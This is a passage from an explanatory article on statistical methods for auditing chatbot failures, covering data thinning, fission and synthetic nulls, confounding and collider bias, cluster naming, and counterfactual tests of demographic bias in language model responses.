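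C(4, k) × C(6, 5 − k) / C(10, 5).

The four failures split evenly between the two halves 48% of the time, split three to one 48% of the time, and all fall in the same half 5% of the time. The numbers of failures in the two halves are independent whatever the prompt's true failure rate. The auditor doesn't have to estimate any noise level, because the number of runs is known.

A pass/fail result from a single run cannot be thinned. It can be used for discovery or for testing, but not both. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that no thinning method can avoid this. A user's group is also a single label, so thinning cannot help when the clustering used the group attribute.

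With repeated runs, the auditor can use the discovery results in any way, including as input to the embedding, to set the number of clusters, or to choose which cluster to report. The auditor then keeps each prompt in its cluster and compares failure rates using the remaining runs. Even a cluster of 12 prompts stays intact, whereas holding out half the prompts might have broken it up.

The conclusion applies to those particular prompts, not to new ones on the same topics. Take 20 clusters of 50 prompts, with five runs of each prompt for discovery and five for testing. The overall failure rate is 10% in both rows of this table:

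| How failures arise | Worst cluster in the discovery runs | Same prompts in the test runs | New prompts on the same topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 10% of the time | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| One prompt in ten always fails, the others never do | 18.5% | 18.5% | 10% |

In the first row, the test runs remove the winner's curse. In the second, the worst cluster contains, by chance, more of the prompts that always fail. The model does fail on 18.5% of that cluster's runs, and more runs would confirm that rate, but its topic is no harder than any other.

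To draw conclusions about a topic, the auditor has to treat prompts, not runs, as the units and base the test on prompts that were not used to choose the cluster. In the second row, the standard error for a cluster's failure rate is 4.2 percentage points no matter how many times the auditor runs each prompt. Treating the 250 test runs as independent would give 1.9 points.

Repeated runs are the better choice when the goal is to test these particular prompts. For example, a regulator might require a chatbot to pass a fixed set of questions about emergency medicine, or a company might want to know whether it has corrected the cases in a list of complaints.

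The runs also have to be independent. The auditor should start a new conversation each time and make sure the system isn't returning a stored answer. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, ten runs contain no more information than one. If the scoring software misjudges the responses to a prompt, it will probably do so in both halves, so the test runs will confirm the mistake.

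### Fission for single pass/fail results

Data fission also divides each observation, but the parts don't have to be independent. The analyst only has to know how the test part depends on the discovery part, so fission can work on binary data.

In a simple version, the auditor makes a noisy copy of the failure codes by flipping each one with a probability of 20%. The auditor uses the noisy codes to find clusters, then tests the real codes while allowing for what the noisy ones reveal. If a response had a 20% chance of failing and its noisy code is 1, the chance that it really failed is

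(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%.

If the noisy code is 0, the chance of a real failure is about 6%. A cluster with many noisy 1s should therefore contain many real failures, even if nothing is wrong with its topic.

The correction is easy if every response has the same chance of failing, but usually some prompts are harder than others. For example, if ten responses all have noisy codes of 1 and each had a 20% chance of failing, the auditor should expect half of them to be real failures. If five had no chance of failing and the other five had a 40% chance, the average would still be 20%, but the auditor should expect only 36% to be real failures. The auditor therefore can't infer the average failure rate from the real codes without also knowing how much the prompts vary in difficulty.

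Neufeld and colleagues describe this kind of entanglement as the main difficulty with fission. Standard software can't do the calculation. Researchers have developed methods for some logistic regressions and for networks, but an auditor comparing average failure rates between clusters would need a new method.

### How the methods compare on real cells

Neufeld and colleagues compared several methods on blood cells whose types were known from a separate laboratory technique. The negative control used 1,000 monocytes (a single type of white blood cell) and 1,000 genes that were not among the most variable. The positive control used a mix of 1,999 monocytes and B cells, with the 1,000 most variable genes. In each case, they formed two clusters with k-means and tested every gene for a difference between them.

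Gene activity is measured by counting molecules, so researchers used versions of thinning designed for counts. Poisson thinning assigns each molecule to one of two parts at random, and the parts are independent if the variance of the counts equals their mean. Negative binomial thinning allows a larger variance, but the analyst has to estimate how much larger. Negative binomial fission doesn't need that estimate.

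In the negative control, the p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1. The classical test's p-values were furthest from this. Both kinds of thinning did better but still gave p-values that were too small, and fission did slightly better than thinning. The conditional p-values were spread reasonably evenly, although the data were clearly not normal. However, the conditional method did much worse when Neufeld and colleagues made small changes to how they constructed the negative control.

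In the positive control, every method recovered the two cell types almost perfectly:

| Method | Genes with p < 0.01 | Of these, also found by the classical test |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test | 800 | 800 |
| Poisson thinning | 714 | 703 |
| Negative binomial thinning | 693 | 682 |
| Negative binomial fission | 644 | 570 |
| Conditional p-values | 686 | 633 |

The corrected methods found 11% to 20% fewer genes than the classical test. This reduction is modest, but the two cell types were very distinct. The table doesn't show which method is best, because nobody knows how many genes differ between the cell types. As Neufeld and colleagues point out, Poisson thinning may have found more genes than the conditional method because it is more powerful or because it made more false discoveries.

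Hivert and colleagues (2024), in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, explain why thinning can fail on such data. They applied negative binomial thinning to 454 granulocytes, another type of white blood cell, from one donor's bone marrow. It gave too many small p-values, mainly because the activity of different genes is correlated. They also identify a more basic problem, which is that thinning requires the correct amount of extra variance for each cell type, but an analyst who hasn't yet found the cell types can only estimate it from all the cells together. As with σ, the analyst would need to know the clusters to estimate the quantity used to test them.

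Thinning word counts can produce two parts that are dependent. Suppose "dosage" appears once per response on average, but the counts have a variance of 5 because a response that uses the word tends to repeat it. If an auditor randomly assigns each occurrence to one of two parts with equal probability, the counts in the two parts have a correlation of (5 − 1)/(5 + 1), or 0.67. Clusters found in one part would then differ in the other even if there were no real groups. Splitting repeated runs of each prompt into two halves avoids this problem as long as the runs of each prompt are independent, even if failure rates vary widely between prompts.

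### Rerunning everything on data without a disparity

A synthetic null uses simulation instead of a mathematical derivation. The analyst creates many artificial datasets in which there is nothing to find, runs the whole analysis on each, and checks how often the result is as strong as the one from the real data. Bi and colleagues give the example of ClusterDE, a method for single-cell data. It generates synthetic cells of a single type, clusters them, and looks for genes that differ between the clusters. Any it finds are false discoveries, which it uses as a baseline for assessing the genes found in the real data.

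When an audit's clusters depend on the failure codes, the simplest way to create a synthetic null is to shuffle the codes and cluster again. In the earlier example of 2,000 responses, the auditor gave the failure codes a weight of 1.5, which multiplied chance differences by 1.56. Suppose the two clusters have about 1,000 responses each and their failure rates differ by 4.5 percentage points. An ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.012. But if the auditor shuffles the codes 999 times and reruns k-means with the same weight after each shuffle, about 11% of the shuffled datasets will have a difference at least that large, so the correct p-value is about 0.11.

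The same procedure can account for the search among clusters. If the auditor reported the worst of eight clusters, they should also take the worst cluster from each artificial dataset. The auditor has to automate every choice that used the failure codes. If a language model merged clusters or picked out the interesting ones after seeing the failures, it has to do so again for each artificial dataset, which could be expensive. Choices made by hand are hard to include.

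This approach gives only an unconditional guarantee, which is why Neufeld and colleagues left ClusterDE out of their comparison.

The harder task is to make the artificial data realistic. According to Bi and colleagues, the synthetic null has to reproduce the features of the data that create false separation between clusters. For example, splitting 200 normally distributed values at the median gives a t statistic of about 18.7, give or take 1. Values spread evenly over a range contain no groups either, but the same split gives a t of about 24.5. An analyst who compared the evenly spread values with artificial normal data would wrongly conclude that they contained real groups.

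In an audit, the artificial data should preserve every pattern that the auditor doesn't want to count as a disparity:

- If some users contributed several responses, their failures should stay related.
- If medical questions are harder than cooking questions for everyone, they should remain harder. A free shuffle of the failure codes would remove that difference, so the test would detect it.
- If the groups ask about different things, they should continue to do so.

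To test for a group disparity within topics, for example, the auditor could estimate each prompt's chance of failure from its topic and length but not the user's group, then generate new failure codes from those chances and repeat the whole analysis. Unlike the free shuffle, this method relies on a model of what makes prompts difficult. As in the simulated city audits, the test can flag innocent differences if the model explains too little, and it can miss real ones if the model includes a stand-in for group, such as dialect.

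### Which method fits which audit

Most audits don't need the more specialized methods. If an auditor tests several clusters or picks the worst one, the choices in this table still need a correction for that search, unless the procedure already includes one.

| Audit | Suitable method | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters based on prompts alone, test of failure rates | Ordinary test | The auditor chose the settings without looking at the failures |
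| Clusters based on text alone, test of a group's share | Ordinary test | The auditor chose the settings without looking at the group labels |
| Clusters influenced by failures, new prompts easy to obtain | Test on new or held-out prompts | A frozen cluster rule that doesn't use the scores |
| Clusters influenced by failures, fixed list of prompts | Repeated runs, half for discovery and half for testing | Independent runs, and conclusions only about those prompts |
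| Clusters influenced by failures, one outcome per person and too few people to split | Synthetic null, rerunning the whole analysis | Realistic artificial data and automated choices |
| Clusters influenced by the group attribute, test of a group's share | Shuffle the group labels and cluster again each time | A fixed rule for choosing the cluster to test |
| Test of whether two clusters of text differ in content | Conditional p-value, such as Chen and Gao's 2026 test | Few dimensions, roughly normal data and a pair chosen by a stated rule |
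| Test of individual words after clustering by word counts | Synthetic null | Artificial text that repeats words as real text does |

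## Does a significant cluster show bias against a group?

A valid p-value can rule out chance as a likely explanation for a disparity, but it cannot identify the cause. In the running example, 34 of the 50 failures in the medical cluster came from group A. The p-value was 0.0022, or 0.018 after correcting for eight clusters. The disparity is real even though the chatbot treats the two groups alike.

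### Who asked the medical questions

Suppose the auditor now sorts all 2,000 questions by topic, including the 1,600 that the chatbot answered successfully:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 340 | 160 |
| Medical failures | 34 (10%) | 16 (10%) |
| Other questions | 660 | 840 |
| Other failures | 154 (23.3%) | 196 (23.3%) |
| All failures | 188 (18.8%) | 212 (21.2%) |

Group A has about twice as many medical failures because it asked about twice as many medical questions. In both groups, the chatbot fails on 10% of medical questions and 23.3% of other questions. Group B's overall failure rate is higher only because B asked fewer medical questions, which the chatbot fails on less often. This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor (here, topic) is related to both group and failure and creates an association between them.

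It happens in real conversations too. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that models recommended lower salaries after conversations about job searches, which younger users had more often. This helps explain why younger users got slightly lower recommendations on average. This effect can occur without the model inferring anyone's age. When the researchers had a larger model, Kimi K2.6, guess users' ages from their conversations, it scored slightly worse than if it had always guessed the most common age group.

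### Two null hypotheses

An auditor who asks whether a model is biased could be testing either of these:

- No association: group is independent of content and failure taken together.
- Equal treatment: among prompts with the same content, group is independent of failure.

In the running example, the no-association hypothesis is false because the groups ask about different things, but the counts fit the equal-treatment hypothesis perfectly. The exact test on the medical cluster checks only for an association between group and content, so its p-value is not evidence of unequal treatment.

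To test equal treatment, the auditor needs the successes as well as the failures. One standard method is the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test:

1. Sort all the prompts by topic, without looking at the responses.
2. For each topic, calculate how many failures group A would have if failures were in proportion to prompts. For medical questions, this is 50 × 340/500 = 34. For the rest, it is 350 × 660/1,500 = 154.
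3. Subtract these numbers from A's actual failures, add up the differences across topics, and divide by the standard error of the sum.

Here both differences are zero. But if group A had asked only 250 of the 500 medical questions, its expected number of medical failures would have been 25. The same 34 and 16 failures would then give failure rates of 13.6% and 6.4%, and the difference would have a p-value of about 0.01. The medical cluster would be identical in both cases, so analyzing it alone could not distinguish them.

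Because the test adds up the differences, a disparity against A on one topic can cancel out a disparity against B on another. The auditor should also compare the groups topic by topic, correcting for the number of topics.

Even a perfect match like this one doesn't prove equal treatment. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in medical failure rates runs from about −5.6 to +5.6 percentage points, so a fairly large gap could have gone undetected.

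The topics may also be too broad. Suppose the chatbot fails on 20% of questions about drug doses and 5% of other medical questions, whoever asks. If half of A's medical questions and a fifth of B's are about doses, the chatbot will fail on 12.5% of A's medical questions and 8% of B's. An auditor who treated "medical" as a single topic would wrongly report unequal treatment.

This makes it hard to interpret a disparity that remains after adjusting for topic. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their regressions, the influence of demographic characteristics on the models' advice fell by only about 14%. In one of their two datasets, the topics were 22 broad clusters that left out 30% of the conversations. The remaining influence could therefore come from finer differences in content, from writing style, or from the models reacting to who the users were.

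### Unequal burdens

Some people would still object to the chatbot in the running example because group A received 34 bad medical answers and group B received 16. If bad medical advice is especially harmful, this difference matters whatever caused it. The relevant p-value then comes from the comparison with all 2,000 responses and is about 0.015.

Under European law, a rule can be indirectly discriminatory even if it does not mention the group it disadvantages. Holstege and colleagues cite a 2012 case in which the EU's Court of Justice found indirect discrimination in pension rules that treated part-time workers differently. The rules did not mention sex, but more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women. Such a rule can still be lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

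The Dutch student-grant rule is a strong reason to look at burdens. The government later apologized for the rule, but a test of equal treatment that adjusted for education, age and distance from parents would have found nothing wrong with it, because any two students who matched on those characteristics got the same score. Holstege and colleagues instead asked, without adjusting for anything, whether students with a non-European migration background were more likely to be classed as high risk.

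Explaining a gap between groups does not necessarily justify it. In the experiment by Neplenbroek and colleagues, topic explained part of the gap, but every user asked the same salary questions, and an earlier chat about job searches has no bearing on what a public relations specialist should earn. The gaps were small, however. Where groups differed significantly, the average gap in recommended salary between the two most different groups was about $360, while recommendations after individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000.

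A claim that one group bears a greater burden depends on which failures count. Group A has more medical failures, but group B has more failures overall, so the auditor has to decide which failures matter before seeing the data. The number of failures per 1,000 responses also doesn't account for how often each group uses the chatbot.

The two kinds of disparity need different fixes. If group A sees more failures only because it asks more medical questions, improving the chatbot's medical answers would help everyone, and A the most. If the chatbot answers the same question worse for A, its developer has to find out what triggers the worse answers.

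### When the auditor sees only the failures

In the running example, A's share of the medical failures (68%) is the same as its share of the medical questions. The two shares match whenever the chatbot treats the groups equally within a topic. When it doesn't, the failures can show a relation between group and topic that does not exist among the questions.

Suppose each group in another audit asks 500 medical questions and 500 other questions. The chatbot fails group B on 25% of the medical questions and 5% of the others. Both rates are 20 points higher for group A.

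| | Group A | Group B | Share from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Other questions | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Medical failures | 225 | 125 | 64% |
| Other failures | 125 | 25 | 83% |

The chatbot fails group A on 45% of medical questions and group B on 25%. But group B's failures are mostly medical, because the chatbot rarely fails B on anything else. Group B therefore accounts for 36% of the medical failures and only 17% of the others (p < 0.0001). An auditor who saw only the failures might wrongly conclude that the chatbot has a problem with group B's medical questions.

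This is collider bias, which arises when two things both affect whether an item gets into the sample. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a country that tests only health workers and people ill enough to need a hospital. Among those tested, the health workers will have milder cases on average, even if their jobs expose them to more of the virus and make them sicker.

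Griffith and colleagues note that the distortion disappears if the effects of the two causes multiply exactly. Suppose the chatbot fails group B on 15% of medical questions and 5% of others, and fails group A twice as often on both. Group A then accounts for two-thirds of the failures in every cluster. A test that compares the clusters would find no difference, although the chatbot is twice as likely to fail group A on any topic.

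When failures are collected from user complaints, the sample also depends on who complains. If members of one group are more likely to complain about medical errors, they will be over-represented in a medical cluster even if the chatbot makes the same errors for everyone.

*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) shows how looking only at errors can mislead experts. In its user study, ten experts examined a model that answers questions by picking out a phrase from a passage. Four suspected that the model was easily distracted, for instance by a second person's name when the answer was a name. The 192 errors of this kind, 5.7% of the total, seemed to support the idea. But the model was right 80% of the time when the answer was a name, date or similar item, and 79% of the time when the passage also contained others of the same type.

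Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrongly chosen phrase in each of the 192 passages with a meaningless symbol. The model selected the right answer in 48% of cases, another wrong answer in 29%, and the same spot in 23%. So distractors caused some of the errors, although passages containing them were no harder on average.

Comparing failures with successes does not establish a cause either. *TopoBench* (2026), a test of language models on spatial puzzles, compares the reasoning behind right and wrong solutions. On one puzzle, giving up was 69 percentage points more common in the wrong solutions. But the models gave up after their reasoning had gone wrong, so a cluster labelled "gave up" would describe a consequence of the error, not its cause.

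### From a cluster to a named group

Before reporting a cluster of model failures, people usually name it after what they decide its members have in common. The finding then becomes a claim about everything that fits the name, including items that the model got right.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how often such claims are true. They ran Domino and PlaneSpot on an image model that detects objects and showed the resulting clusters to 15 computer science students. For each cluster, the students saw 20 photos and described a group on which they thought the model did badly, such as broccoli on pizza. Johnson and colleagues then looked for more photos that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that type of object overall.

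| What the students saw | Descriptions that were correct |
|---|---|
| Domino clusters | 73% |
| PlaneSpot clusters | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

About four in ten descriptions based on the two tools' clusters were therefore wrong. The model had done badly on the photos in the cluster but not on the wider group they seemed to represent. Johnson and colleagues suspect this happens because the tools look for errors. A tool can collect the few snowy photos that a model got wrong, even if the model does well on snowy photos in general.

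The figures are approximate. Some of the "wrong" descriptions may refer to groups with a real gap of less than 20 points, and each check used at most 40 photos and sometimes only 15. With 15 photos and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 13 points.

A description is no more reliable when the cluster makes obvious sense. When at least 15 of a cluster's 20 photos matched the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the two tools' clusters overall. Three students saw each cluster, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the clusters.

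This is a problem for tools that rank clusters by how coherent they are. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that some clusters are noise, and they prioritize those whose members are close together and wrong in the same way. Both measures use only the failures, so neither can show whether the model gets most other items like those in the cluster right.

One alternative is to define the groups first. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a language model to tag every image with attributes such as background and lighting, then searches for combinations of tags with low accuracy. Each group is defined by its tags, so it covers successes as well as failures. But the tool searches a huge number of combinations and keeps groups as small as ten images, so some will have low accuracy by chance.

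Auditors who already have a cluster can turn its name into a rule and apply it to the whole evaluation set. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this called SemSlicer. In its example, a developer notices that a toxicity filter has flagged a few harmless comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss many related comments, so SemSlicer has a language model decide whether each comment is about Muslims. The developer can then compare the filter's error rate on all the comments that are with its error rate on the rest.

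The description still needs care, because a broad one could hide a problem that affects only comments about Muslims themselves. One of the comments SemSlicer found in this example is about Turkey's government and doesn't mention religion, so it's debatable whether it belongs in the group.

Text about a group is also different from text by its members. If the filter wrongly flags comments that mention Muslims, the errors may affect Muslim users more than others, but the auditor cannot tell without knowing who wrote the comments.

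Even when the auditor knows who the users are, a group can be over-represented in a cluster and still be a small part of it. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which describes the conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues used, 20% of prompts from non-binary people were about gender and LGBTQ+ issues, far more than expected by chance. That was only 14 prompts, while women wrote 168 on the same topic. In the running example, 154 of group A's 188 failures are outside the medical cluster, so calling that cluster "group A's failures" would misdescribe both the cluster and the group.

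### The answers to users under 21

Banyas and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the US-Mexico border is secure and plotted its 100 responses to invented users. A few responses formed a cluster apart from the rest, and when they checked who had received these, all of the users were under 21. The responses in the cluster were simpler and used analogies, such as comparing border documents to a library card. Banyas and colleagues conclude that the model can reframe its answers according to age, but they report no significance test.

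Chance is an unlikely explanation if the match was as close as it sounds. Suppose that six of the 100 users were under 21 and that the cluster consisted of exactly those six. If age made no difference, the probability of such a match would be one in C(100, 6), or about one in 1.2 billion. Banyas and colleagues could have noticed a pattern in any of 8,250 combinations of model, topic and user fact (25 × 15 × 22), but a Bonferroni correction for all of them would still give a p-value of about 0.000007. Correcting for the other age limits they could have chosen would not change the conclusion.

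The harder problem is that the users' descriptions differed in education, occupation and marital status as well as age. A 15-year-old is usually still at school, so the model might have simplified its answer because of the user's education rather than age.

As a control, Banyas and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times on behalf of a single user to measure how much its answers varied. That question was about genetically modified food, so the control doesn't show how much Claude's answers about the border vary for one user.

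It's also unclear whether this is a failure, because Banyas and colleagues say that adapting answers to a child's age may be desirable. A test could confirm that age changes the answers without showing that the change makes them worse.

### Changing only the stated age

A counterfactual test would separate age from the other characteristics. The auditor sends the same prompt twice and changes only the age:

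1. Write new user descriptions and new questions about border security, instead of reusing those that produced the cluster.
2. Make two versions of each, for example with ages 16 and 40. Leave out details that would be odd at either age, since a 16-year-old surgeon might get an unusual answer for other reasons.
3. Decide in advance what to measure, such as whether the response explains the border by analogy.
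4. Send each version in a new conversation, and have someone score the responses without knowing which age produced them.
5. Compare the two versions within each pair.

Suppose there are 100 pairs. In 30 of them only the 16-year-old gets an analogy, in 5 only the 40-year-old does, and in the other 65 both do or neither does. If age made no difference, the analogy in each of the 35 unequal pairs would be equally likely to go to either person, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 5 would be about 0.00002. The auditor could then add pairs with ages 19 and 23 to find out whether anything changes at 21.

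Responses to one prompt are not enough to show bias against a group. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT by changing the user's name. When they asked for "5" simple projects for "ECE", the mix of educational and engineering projects depended on the name, but the difference disappeared when they changed "5" to "some". They note that only the first message of a conversation can be replayed this way, because a different reply might have led the user to write something else next.

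*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* uses a larger version of the same design. It varies the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance in 19 clinical cases while keeping the medical facts the same. Five traits with two values each make 32 versions of every case, or 16 matched pairs for each trait. The study ran every version 25 times.

This design can reveal large disparities that differences in content cannot explain. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a similar experiment by Omar and colleagues with nine models and 1,000 emergency cases. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for patients labelled LGBTQIA+ as for others, although the clinical details were identical.

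The result can depend on how the model learns about the user, however. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six ways of conveying age, gender or race to seven models. They looked for significant differences in 24 combinations of task and characteristic:

| How the model learned about the user | Combinations with significant differences |
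|---|---|
| The user states it in the prompt | 20 of 24 |
| A real earlier conversation | 9 of 24 |
| A name in the system's instructions | 1 of 24 |

Models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users, but only when the prompt or instructions stated their age. On some tasks, the difference between Black and white users reversed depending on which cue signaled the user's race. Weeber and colleagues therefore recommend testing several cues.

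For the border question, stating the age is the right way to check the original finding, because the descriptions Banyas and colleagues used also stated it. But a teenager who never mentions their age might get the same answer as an adult, so the auditor should repeat the test with real teenagers' conversations before drawing conclusions about teenagers in general.

Counterfactual tests also miss anything that comes from differences in what people ask, which Eloundou and colleagues list as a limitation along with differences in writing style. If the auditor in the running example sent every medical question once as a user from group A and once as a user from group B, the failure rates would be equal. The auditor would correctly conclude that the chatbot treats the groups alike, but would not learn that group A receives twice as many bad medical answers.
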